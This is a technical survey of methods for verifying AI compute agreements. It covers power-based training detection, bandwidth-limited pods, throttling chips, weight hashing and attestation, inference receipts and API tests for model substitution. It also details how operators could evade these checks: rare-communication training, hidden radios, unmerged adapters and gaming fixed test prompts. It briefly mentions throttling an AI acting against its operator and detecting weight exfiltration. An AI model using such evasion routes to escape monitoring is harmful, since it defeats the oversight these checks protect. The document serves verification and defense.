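Gargiulo and Kulp show that a real chip's supply current can be used to detect training, but they don't show how well the method works on other chips or in a busy data center. The simulation by Kimpson, Baker and Graham shows that a slow meter could be enough if large facilities behave as modeled. Its training model is based on published measurements, but the false-alarm rate depends on the inference model, which they devised themselves and have not checked against recordings.

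Measurements on real clusters show regular power swings during training. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of up to 64 H100s ten times a second during LoRA fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B. Power rose and fell with the training steps. The swings became more pronounced with more machines, and the standard deviation of total power grew in proportion to the number of machines, as expected from synchronized chips. However, that standard deviation also includes changes during start-up and evaluation. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows a similar square-wave pattern, with regular drops in power on all eight machines training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

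Reports differ widely on the size of the drop. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second, far more than the 30% in the simulation. A deeper drop would make training easier to detect. Evaluation can also cause large changes in power. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 64 chips, total power ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts, with the largest swings during evaluation.

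None of these measurements tests a detector against an operator trying to hide. Vercellino and colleagues took their readings through NVML and a similar tool for ordinary processors, not from an outside meter. But their data is public, covers both training and inference, and has ten readings a second, which is fast enough for the tracker. Running the tracker on it would be an easy first check of the simulation. It would not show how much of the rhythm an outside meter can still detect with power supplies and other equipment between it and the chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to measure that on a real multi-chip system but don't yet have the hardware.

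## Hardware that permits inference and hinders training

A detector can only indicate that a chip may be training, and someone then has to investigate. Hardware could instead make training so slow that cheating isn't worthwhile, while inference stays fast. The verifier would then have to confirm that the restriction is in place, for instance by inspecting cables, but could worry less about ambiguous readings. The drawback is that the restriction also applies to honest operators.

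American rules have already used connection speed to single out chips and clusters. According to Ansari, Executive Order 14110's reporting rule covered clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes the A800 and H800, which NVIDIA made for China after the export rules of October 2022, as basically the A100 and H100 with slower connections. The cut was mild, and DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on H800s, so a limit meant to stop training has to be far stricter.

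### A slow link around a fast group

Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a facility into pods of 128 H100s. Chips within a pod are connected by fast links, but the pod has only a very slow link to everything else. Inference fits inside a pod, and only text has to go in and out. A large training run needs many pods, which have to exchange gradients over these slow links.

Over a link of 1 gigabit per second (125 megabytes per second), sending the 140 gigabytes of gradients for a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 19 minutes, and ordinary training would have to send them at every step. A pod that generates 10,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, needs only 40 kilobytes per second, about 0.03% of the link's capacity.

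Scher and Thiergart do a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. During training, each pod would have to send about 131 gigabytes of gradients per second and receive as much. They estimate that a pod processing prompts for inference needs 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less. They extrapolated the inference figure from a test on 16 chips, so the true ratio could be quite different, but even a large error would leave a wide gap between training and inference.

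An evader could also give each pod a few layers of the model (pipeline parallelism). The pods would then exchange activations instead of gradients for the whole model. This needs less bandwidth, but a token's activations are still much larger than the token. With 5,000 activations of 2 bytes per token, a link of 1 megabit per second could carry the activations for only 12.5 tokens each second. Even if compression made the transfer 100 times faster, training would run about 2,000 times slower than Llama's did.

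### Training that communicates rarely

The main objection is that pods don't have to exchange gradients at every step. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The pods then average the total changes to their weights and continue from the result.

Scher and Thiergart review experiments from 2023 and 2024. With 500 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo performed about as well as ordinary training on a model with 150 million parameters. A replication with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than ordinary training at 125 steps, and worse still at 500. Another method, CocktailSGD, made the gradients 117 times smaller without harming the results, but only in fine-tuning. The models were tiny by frontier standards, but researchers have had two years to improve these methods, so a limit set now should allow for evaders who can do better.

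Scher and Thiergart assume that an evader could exchange data 100 times less often and make each exchange 100 times smaller. The two savings may not fully multiply. If they do, training Llama 3.1 405B would require only 13.1 megabytes per second per pod, and a link of 1 gigabit per second wouldn't slow it. The gap between training and inference would shrink from a factor of 1.5 million to about 150.

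They therefore suggest 1 megabit per second, or 125 kilobytes per second, as an illustrative limit. If a pod computes while it communicates, the limit slows training by a factor of about:

slowdown = cF / (6TB)

- c is the number of bytes sent per parameter in each exchange.
- F is the pod's speed in operations per second.
- T is the number of tokens the pod trains on between exchanges.
- B is the speed of the link in bytes per second.

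For a model with P parameters, sending the data takes cP/B seconds and the training between exchanges takes 6PT/F seconds. The formula divides the first time by the second, so P cancels out. A larger model has more data to send, but training it also takes proportionally longer.

In the Llama example, compression reduces c from 2 bytes to 0.02. At 40% of nominal speed, 128 H100s perform 5.12 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Each pod processes 131,072 tokens per step, or 13.1 million in 100 steps. Training is then about 104 times slower, because each exchange takes 18 hours and the training between exchanges takes ten minutes.

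An evader can reduce the slowdown by compressing more or exchanging less often. The pods would have to train for more than 10,000 steps between exchanges to remove the slowdown entirely at the same level of compression, and the 1.1-billion-parameter model was already doing worse at 500. The verifier can respond by tightening the limit. Scher and Thiergart count 17 bits per token but think compression could reduce this to less than one bit. If so, the link could be 17 times slower without hindering text inference, and the slowdown would rise to a factor of nearly 1,800.

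### Training inside one pod

Whether a factor of 100 is prohibitive depends on how long the run would otherwise have taken. The table gives the training time for a prover with 128 pods (16,384 H100s), using the assumptions of the Llama example and assuming that communicating less often doesn't make the training less effective.

| Operations | 128 pods, fast links | 128 pods, 1 megabit per second | One pod alone |
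|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.8 days | 6 months | 7.4 months |
| 10²⁵ | 18 days | 5 years | 6 years |
| 10²⁶ | 6 months | 51 years | 62 years |

The limit is very effective against a run of 10²⁶ operations. It does much less to enforce a cap of 10²⁴, the level in MIRI's draft agreement, because a single pod can perform that many operations in less than eight months without using the link. The slow link removes most of the benefit of owning 128 pods, so the size of a pod largely determines what a prover can still train.

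Smaller pods would make training slower. A pod of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But small pods make inference less efficient, and some models wouldn't fit. With 2-byte weights, Llama 3.1 405B is too large for a server with eight H100s. A verifier could allow only very small pods where it wants to prevent inference on large models.

Fine-tuning is much harder to prevent than pretraining. The weights, gradients and optimizer state for a model with 405 billion parameters take up about 6.5 terabytes, which fits in the 10.2 terabytes of memory in a pod of 128 H100s. Forward-only fine-tuning can also use many pods at once. If every pod generates the same random weight shifts from shared seeds, the pods need to exchange only seeds and scores, which take a few bytes each.

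Reinforcement learning falls in between. Sending all 140 gigabytes of a model's weights to a pod that generates attempts would take 13 days at 1 megabit per second. An adapter with 0.4% as many parameters would take about 75 minutes. Pods can also generate synthetic data for a model trained elsewhere, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the limit would do little to slow training if most of the computation went into generating such data.

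The limit is therefore best suited to preventing large pretraining runs. An inference-only rule or a model freeze would need other checks as well.

### Keeping the link slow

Scher and Thiergart rate bandwidth limits as highly feasible and think they could be ready in less than two years. Most of the technology exists. Standard Ethernet cables typically carry at least 1 gigabit per second, so replacing fast cables with ordinary ones wouldn't limit bandwidth enough. Inspectors and cameras could check the network equipment, and a verifier could record the little traffic that passes through it as evidence.

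A hidden radio would get around the suggested limit of 1 megabit per second. A 5G phone connection can carry about 500 megabits per second, and researchers have trained models with 1 billion parameters over connections of that speed. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

Honest operators also need to load new models. At 1 megabit per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows a fast connection, perhaps every 48 hours, but pods could also use these periods to combine their training about 180 times a year. At 400 gigabits per second, a pod could send a full copy of the weights in about 16 seconds. Allowing data into the pod but not out during these periods, and checking that its hash matches an approved model's, would probably prevent most such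 training.

Text inference would hardly slow down, but image and video inference would. At 1 megabit per second, a pod needs 8 seconds to send a single 1-megabyte image. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting most pods to text and supervising the others more closely.

A facility's operator could restore the fast cables quickly. That is useful if large training runs later become safe, but it also lets a state leave the agreement easily. Building the restriction into the chips would make it more durable. O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypted connections between components, which could limit how many accelerators work together. Such a limit might also cover gaming chips, which some customers have connected in large numbers to train AI, in breach of NVIDIA's terms of service.

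### Chips that slow selected work

A chip's design can also favor some kinds of computation over others. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose circuits that restrict parts of a chip's memory system while it runs. They tested these on a simulated A100, using matrix multiplications typical of reading prompts and generating text. The table shows how much the chip slowed when each resource fell to an eighth of its normal level or, for the delay, rose to eight times normal.

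| Restriction | Reading prompts | Generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache (fast memory shared by the chip's cores) | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay in reaching the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer responses from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to each core's own memory | 63% | 17% |

Reading prompts involves large multiplications that reuse the same data, so it benefits from a large cache. Text generation reuses little data and has less computation to do while it waits for memory, so a longer memory delay slows it more. The circuits are small, adding at most about 10,000 storage elements per restriction. The slowest restriction took about 80,000 clock cycles to reach full effect, or 57 microseconds at the A100's normal speed.

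These tests concern inference, but training uses a chip's hardware in much the same way as reading a prompt does. A chip with a small cache might therefore train at about a fifth of normal speed but generate text at almost normal speed.

Using a smaller cache to enforce an inference-only rule has two problems. First, an inference service also has to read prompts, so the operator would either accept slow reading or use some unrestricted chips, which could also be used for training. Second, a fivefold slowdown is small compared with what a slow link can cause, and a state could offset it by using five times as many chips or rewriting its programs to need less cache. Combining restrictions would help, since Ma and colleagues found that a smaller cache and slower main memory together reduce speed by more than their separate effects would predict.

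Ma and colleagues want to use the restriction for a different purpose, to slow down an AI system that may be acting against its operator's wishes, without shutting down the whole chip. This requires someone or something to decide when to trigger the restriction. A treaty could avoid that decision by making the restriction permanent, but the chips would also be worse at permitted work.

Designers can also work around a restriction. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* searched for designs that would comply with the export rules and still run language models well. The best designs read prompts 4% faster and generated text 27% faster than a restricted chip used for comparison. The paper argues that rules should specify features of a chip's architecture, and shows how such rules could lead to gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI.

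A more drastic approach is to build chips without the operations that training needs. Scher and Thiergart note that some inference chips already lack the operations for a backward pass, but a capable evader might approximate those operations or run them on other chips. Forward-only training doesn't need a backward pass. Scher and Thiergart think inference-only chips could work for domestic regulation but may prove effectively impossible to secure against a state. They expect at least two years of development and testing before mass production.

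A chip could also stop after a licensed number of operations. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small circuits spread across the chip that each check the license and count down the allowance. They would take up less than 1% of an H100. But training and running a model use up the allowance in the same way, so this design would restrict both. Ansari ranks enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms for governing AI.

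### Weights fixed in silicon

A manufacturer can prevent changes to the base weights by building them into the chip's circuits. Ordinary accelerators load weights into rewritable memory. In read-only memory, the physical pattern of transistors and connections determines each bit, so no program can change it. The October 2026 working paper that proposed halting production of training chips included inference chips of this kind.

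Fixed weights rule out forward-only training as well as the backward pass, because forward-only training has to shift the weights and then update them, and the chip allows neither. The chip can still generate text for training another model, or attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning at another site.

Operators might want chips with built-in weights anyway, because placing the weights beside the arithmetic units could avoid most of the memory traffic that slows text generation on an ordinary accelerator. But the weights take up a lot of space. At 4 bits each, 70 billion parameters require 280 billion bits. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so with one transistor per bit, the weights alone would fill three and a half chips of that size.

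The chip would still need rewritable memory for prompts and the key-value cache. If its designers also provided memory and circuits for adapters, an operator could change the model's behavior without changing the base weights.

The greatest drawback of fixing a model's weights in the chip is losing the ability to correct them. If researchers discover a dangerous ability or a backdoor after approval, the operator of an ordinary accelerator can load a corrected version. With fixed weights, the operator can filter the model's inputs and outputs or have replacement chips manufactured. Replacement would be slow and expensive, so operators and governments would face pressure to keep using a model with known faults.

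Adapters offer a cheaper way to correct some faults, but an operator could also use them to make forbidden changes. The chip could accept only adapters that a regulator has signed, but anyone who bypassed the signature check could still change the model's behavior, even though the weights on the chip are fixed.

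## Proving that deployed weights are the approved ones

On ordinary accelerators, a model freeze needs evidence that the weights in use are the approved ones. An operator who says that a service runs the approved model is making four separate claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The chip loaded the approved file | A signed hash of the weights as they entered memory |
| The approved weights are still in memory | Protection against later changes, or a new hash at a random time |
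| Those weights produced this output | A receipt from the computation, which the verifier checks by re-running it |
| Every user gets outputs from those weights | Random checks on a complete record of traffic, or statistical tests from outside |

*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) suggests including a hash of the weights with each execution. But an operator could attach the approved model's hash to an answer from a different model. To prevent this, something outside the operator's control has to compute the hash and connect it to the answer.

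### From an approved hash to a signed report

To show that the chips loaded the approved file, the parties could proceed as follows:

1. The evaluator splits the approved weights into shards, hashes each shard and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The regulator records the top hash.
2. When the operator starts the service, the firmware on each chip hashes the shard as it enters memory.
3. The verifier sends each chip a new random number, called a challenge.
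4. The chip signs a report with its shard's hash, its firmware version and the challenge.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and firmware versions, then combines the shard hashes and compares the result with the approved top hash.

For four shards W₁ to W₄, the top hash is:

H( H(H(W₁) ∘ H(W₂)) ∘ H(H(W₃) ∘ H(W₄)) )

A verifier who wants to check only W₁ needs the hash of W₁, the hash of W₂ and the combined hash of the other two. The same method works for much smaller pieces of a model. A 140-gigabyte model contains 35,000 blocks of 4 megabytes, and 16 hashes (512 bytes) are enough to prove that any one block belongs to it.

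Without the challenge, the operator could send an old report from a time when the chip held the approved model. The challenge proves only that the chip signed the report recently, so the firmware also has to discard the stored hash whenever a program loads new weights. These checks depend on the signing key staying secret.

Existing chips would do the hashing in their own firmware or in software that the firmware has checked. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" inside the same tamper-proof enclosure as the AI chip. All data to and from the chip would pass through this processor, so it could hash the weights as they enter and sign the result. It could also encrypt a model so that only particular chips can decrypt it. That would control where an approved model runs, but stopping those chips from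 running other models would require another rule.

### Copies in another format

Rounding each weight from 2 bytes to 1 produces a different file with an unrelated hash, even if the model behaves almost identically. Dividing the same weights among four chips instead of two also changes every shard's hash, and therefore the top hash.

The evaluator can solve the sharding problem fairly simply by dividing each weight matrix into small tiles and hashing the tiles in a fixed order. As long as every shard consists of whole tiles, the top hash is the same whether the weights are split across two, four or eight chips.

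Quantizing needs a certificate that links the original file to the quantized one. It would list the hash of the original, the conversion program and its settings, any sample data the program uses to choose the rounding, and the hash of the result. A verifier with access to the original could repeat the conversion, and would get an identical file if the program always rounds in the same way. Simple rounding needs only one pass through the weights, so repeating it takes little computation.

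The hash of a quantized model also has to cover its scale factors, since the same stored numbers represent different weights under a different scale. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a system for proving inference, computes SHA-256 hashes of both the quantized weights and the scaling data for activations. These hashes don't cover adapters or prompts.

Even with a certificate, a strict freeze would require separate approval of the converted file, because the certificate proves where the file came from but not how the model behaves.

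### Between loading and use

A report on which weights the chip loaded doesn't show that it still holds them later, because any program that can write to the chip's memory may have changed them since by training them, merging in an adapter or copying in another model.

The firmware could make the region that holds the weights read-only after hashing it. Otherwise it has to hash the weights again from time to time. Suppose two H100s share a model with 140 gigabytes of weights, so each holds 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the shard takes:

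70 / 3,350 ≈ 0.021 seconds, or 21 milliseconds

Hashing would probably take longer. SHA-256 processes a single file in sequence, and an ordinary processor core that hashes 2 gigabytes per second would need 35 seconds. A hash tree lets the chip hash thousands of blocks in parallel. If the chip hashed at a tenth of its reading speed, the check would take about 0.2 seconds. Running it once an hour would use less than 0.01% of the chip's time.

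As with a weight snapshot, the firmware would have to freeze the chip first, at a random moment.

The firmware could save time by hashing a random sample of blocks, but this would reliably detect only widespread changes. The 70-gigabyte shard has 17,500 blocks of 4 megabytes. Full fine-tuning would alter nearly all of them, so checking a handful would expose it. If someone had altered only one block, a sample of 100 would include it less than 0.6% of the time. A full check takes only 0.2 seconds, so there is little reason to rely on sampling.

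Faults in GPU memory can also alter weights after loading, either by accident or because an attacker provokes them. A single wrong bit can matter, since flipping the highest exponent bit of a BF16 weight of 0.02 turns it into roughly 7 × 10³⁶.

Data-center chips have error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits alongside each group of data. It can typically repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two. This corrects or detects most accidental errors, but it doesn't catch a program that writes new weights in the normal way, because the memory computes new extra bits to match them.

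A periodic hash would expose both faults and deliberate changes, and the hash tree would show which blocks differ. A single wrong bit in a block is probably a fault, while thousands of slightly different weights suggest training. In either case, the operator can reload the affected blocks from the approved file.

### Receipts for individual outputs

Even if a chip holds the approved weights, an answer may have come from another chip. A verifier can check the answer by running the approved model on the same prompt and comparing the results, but small rounding differences can change the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, although it always chose the most probable token.

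The verifier can avoid this problem by feeding the prompt and the operator's answer through the model together, rather than generating a new answer. It then checks whether the model would have produced each token at that point. This is also faster, because the chip can process all the tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that it is three to five times faster. At that speed, a verifier would need about 20 to 33 chips to re-run 1% of the output of 10,000 chips.

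*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the operator save a compact record for each answer. Every 32 tokens, the chip stores the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer. Rounding differences affect large values less than small ones. A polynomial encodes the stored positions and values in 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of 32 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B.

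The verifier recomputes the activations and compares the two parts of each number, its exponent (which sets its rough size) and its remaining digits. It rejects the receipt if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the other digits differ too much on average. The gap between honest and dishonest answers was wide:

| Difference between the operator's run and the verifier's | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
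|---|---|
| Other chips or attention software, same model | At most 28 |
| An added instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues had no false alarms or missed detections in these tests. Making a receipt took 0.26 milliseconds per token on a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking one took 81 milliseconds. zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system, takes 986 seconds per token for the commitment alone on a model of the same size.

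However, the receipt shows only that the approved model processed the text, which a smaller model may have written. The operator would still have to run the approved model to make the receipt, so this would save only limited computation, but an operator with a forbidden model may not care about savings. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a reasoning model on computers contributed by strangers, used these receipts and added a check on token probabilities. When a smaller model writes the text, the larger model's probabilities for the tokens cluster near 0 and 1.

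### Checking the choice of each token

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, checks the choice of tokens directly. A language model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ. Many servers then add a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a temperature T that controls how varied the answers are, and choose the token with the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed that produced the random numbers, it can repeat the choice. For a claimed token c, it computes:

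d = max(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

If the verifier would have chosen the same token, d is zero. In honest runs this happens for over 98% of tokens, and the rest usually come from near ties. The verifier limits extreme values of d, averages the results over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

With this method, about 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. Detecting 8-bit quantization of the key-value cache alone took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The operator only has to save the text and the seed.

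A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares a compressed copy of the model's activations and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. It is more sensitive because activations can differ even when the chosen token is the same. But like TOPLOC, it can't show that the approved model chose the text. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparison to detect stolen weights hidden in a model's answers. A separate server re-runs the answers, so the machines that serve users don't have to be trustworthy. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the original amount. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than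 200 days instead of one. The false-alarm rate is unclear, because the paper gives it as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

All these methods require the verifier's machine to hold the approved weights and read users' prompts, which is another use for a cluster that both sides trust. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid the re-run. Its commitments to the computation add 0.97% to the operator's running time on LLaMA2, and checking them takes the user 0.12% of the inference time. *Seal, Then Sample* reduces the computation needed for zero-knowledge proofs by proving only a random selection of the model's layers, on models with up to 70 billion parameters. But it proves a later calculation in a standard integer format, which isn't evidence that the original floating-point run took place.

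### The smallest change that outputs reveal

The important case for a model freeze is a slightly altered copy of the approved model. A hash detects a change of even one bit, but receipts are far less sensitive because they have to tolerate the rounding differences that arise in honest runs. Ong and colleagues warn that small fine-tuning updates are significantly harder to detect than a switch to a different model. Karvonen and colleagues introduced faults in quantization and sampling, but not in training.

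The most sensitive output test comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send a model the single letter "x" and read the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These fluctuate slightly, so they repeat the request ten times and average the values for each token. They do the same at another time and calculate the average difference:

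S = (1/n) · Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. They test whether S is larger than chance would explain by shuffling the measurements between the two groups many times and recalculating S each time.

The test was run on 290 altered copies of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, or the removal of about one weight in a thousand. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect, both with this test and with the two older tests used for comparison. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the older tests.

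A regulator could run the same test with the approved model as the reference. But in the experiment, the original and altered models ran on the same inference software. Differences between an operator's system and the regulator's could hide a small change. The operator might also recognize a fixed prompt and send it to the approved model. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities, though a rule could require the others to return them.

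Four months of monitoring 189 services revealed many likely changes. At Fireworks, one of the providers, services changed about 2.2 times a year on average. The test can't show whether the provider changed the weights, the software or the hardware, so a verifier would have to investigate each alarm.

### Testing a service from outside

An outside tester usually sees only text, and the operator may send just a fraction of requests to another model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tested whether 200 ordinary requests could reveal this. They run each answer through the claimed model and measure how surprising it is:

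z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

The surprise sₜ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to token t. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of sₜ over tokens sampled from the model. A typical answer scores near zero. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which shift all the scores together, so the tester first finds the temperature that centers them. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm only if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

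Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 honest services, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. They then made mixtures in which 10% of the answers came from another model. The table gives the share of tests that caught the substitution when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B:

| Model behind 10% of answers | Up to 30 tokens per answer | Up to 400 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
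| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

Qwen3.6-27B is the previous version of the claimed model. Even when longer answers from its developer's service made up a quarter of the total, the test caught the substitution at most 7% of the time. This is discouraging for a freeze, because a secretly fine-tuned copy would probably resemble the approved model even more closely than its predecessor does. The test can also raise an alarm over permitted weights. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged that provider 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones.

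Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers instead. Models are bad at randomness, and each has its own biases. A classifier learns which answers are unusual for the claimed model, and the tester can estimate the fraction ε of requests that go to a known substitute:

ε = (f − α) / (q − α)

Here f is the share of unusual answers from the service, α is the share expected from the claimed model, and q is the share expected from the substitute. If α is 1%, q is 60% and f is 18.7%, then ε is 30%. For pairs of models with clearly different biases, the method caught a 30% substitution 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests.

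It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because they used different quantization or software. Under a strict freeze, unapproved quantization is a violation, but different software may be harmless. Zhang and colleagues also describe research in which someone fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for repeated monitoring that searches for prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely. A small change in the model can then change which token it chooses, so the test needs only the chosen tokens. It costs about a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

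### Covering every user

No test from outside can establish that every user gets the approved model. If an operator sends one request in 10,000 to another model, a tester who sends 200 requests has a 2% chance of reaching that model. An operator that recognizes the tester, or reserves the other model for particular customers, can reduce that chance to zero.

A verifier with access to the data center can do better by sampling from all the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps that hash everything entering or leaving the data center. The verifier keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks records at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the computation. By the same arithmetic as for segments of a training run, 3,200 checks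 have a 96% chance of finding a false record if 0.1% of the records are false. If one record in 10,000 is false, about 30,000 checks give a 95% chance. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much traffic the data center handles.

A re-run won't always expose a false record. A short answer may contain too few tokens for Token-DiFR, so activation receipts would be more useful for short answers. An answer from a lightly fine-tuned model might pass both checks. The taps also have to cover every connection. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it, and they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

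### Commercial confidential computing

Cloud providers sell access to trusted execution environments under the name "confidential computing". *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) lists services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and hardware support from Intel, AMD, ARM and NVIDIA. Such a service attests the hardware, the firmware and the software that the customer starts, but its standard report usually does not cover the weights.

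In 2026, these services can support some of the four claims, but mostly with software that the customer adds:

| Claim | Support from a confidential-computing service |
|---|---|
| The chip loaded the approved file | Yes, if the attested software hashes the weights and rejects any others |
| The approved weights are still in memory | Indirectly, if the attested software can't change them and the hardware keeps other programs out |
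| Those weights produced this output | Yes, if the attested software also signs the output or encrypts it for the user |
| Every user gets outputs from those weights | No, because the operator can run other machines outside the service |

The most practical arrangement would be an approved inference program that contains the approved hash and has no function for updating weights. The verifier would have to inspect that program. Cloud customers normally choose their own software and use confidential computing to protect it from the cloud provider. But under a freeze, the customer may be the one trying to cheat, and attesting a program that permits fine-tuning would be of little use.

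Users' devices could also refuse to send requests to any machine without the right attestation. Apple devices do this with Private Cloud Compute, checking the attested server software against a public log. A regulator could publish hashes of approved weights in the same way, but this wouldn't expose a customer who had agreed to use a forbidden model.

Large models also need protection across many chips. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs that use several GPUs, but that NVIDIA had suggested its next generation would. NVIDIA advertises encrypted links between chips for that generation, Blackwell. A verifier would still need a report from every chip that holds part of the model, since one unattested chip could use different weights for its part.

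## Changing a model's behavior while its base weights stay the same

A matching hash shows that the chips hold the approved base weights. A regulator usually wants to know whether the service behaves like the model that the evaluators tested. The argument from one to the other goes roughly like this:

1. The base weights on the chips are identical to the approved ones.
2. A model's base weights determine its behavior.
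3. So the model behaves as it did in the evaluation.

Step 2 is false for any real service. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, define the output y of a service with an adapter as:

y = Generate(W₀, ΔW, x; θ)

W₀ is the base weights, ΔW is the change that the adapter makes, x is the input, and θ covers how the service splits text into tokens, rounds numbers and chooses each token. Some services also alter the model's activations while it runs, and most put other software between the model and the user. The conclusion follows only if the added parameters, inputs, activations, output selection and surrounding software also stay within what the evaluators tested. Users keep asking new questions, but the operator can keep its own part of the input the same, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation).

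The table gives typical sizes at 2 bytes per value. The vector sizes are for a model that represents each token with 4,096 values, and the cache figure is for Llama 3 70B.

| Source of change | What the operator stores | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter, rank 16 | 262 kilobytes per 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Chip memory, separate from the base weights |
| 100 learned prompt vectors | 0.8 megabytes | Chip memory, as extra input |
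| System prompt of 2,000 tokens | A few kilobytes of text | The host, plus about 650 megabytes in the key-value cache |
| Steering vectors for four layers | 33 kilobytes | Chip memory |
| Decoding settings | A few numbers | The serving program |
| Retrieved documents and memory | Any amount of text | Outside storage, then the key-value cache |
| Tools and surrounding software | Programs | The host or other machines |

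A hash of the base weights covers none of these. It detects an adapter only if the operator merges the adapter into the weights.

### An adapter beside the weights

A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 values. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 adds a 4,096 × 16 matrix B and a 16 × 4,096 matrix A:

4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 values

This is 0.78% of the number of values in W. An operator can merge the adapter by replacing W with W + γBA, where γ is a scale factor. The stored weights are then different, so the hash changes. Alternatively, the chip can keep the adapter separate and add its contribution to each result. For an input h:

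(W + γBA)h = Wh + γB(Ah)

The left side is the merged version and the right side is the separate one. They give the same result apart from rounding, but the separate version leaves W unchanged, so W's hash still matches. It takes only 0.78% more multiplications for this matrix.

Both methods are in ordinary use. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of misaligned models, merged some adapters and loaded others on top of the base model. Keeping adapters separate is useful for commercial serving because one server can hold many of them in memory and answer requests for all of them together, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains. Two customers can therefore get differently fine-tuned models from the same base weights at the same moment, even if those weights are read-only.

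Some serving systems would complicate a hash check even for an honest operator. dLoRA switches between merging adapters into the base weights and keeping them separate, and a check would fail while they are merged. Subtracting the adapter afterward might not restore every weight exactly, because of rounding, so the operator would have to reload the approved file. Another system, S-LoRA, manages adapters and the key-value cache in one shared pool of memory. Firmware that ignored this pool because the cache keeps changing would miss the adapters too.

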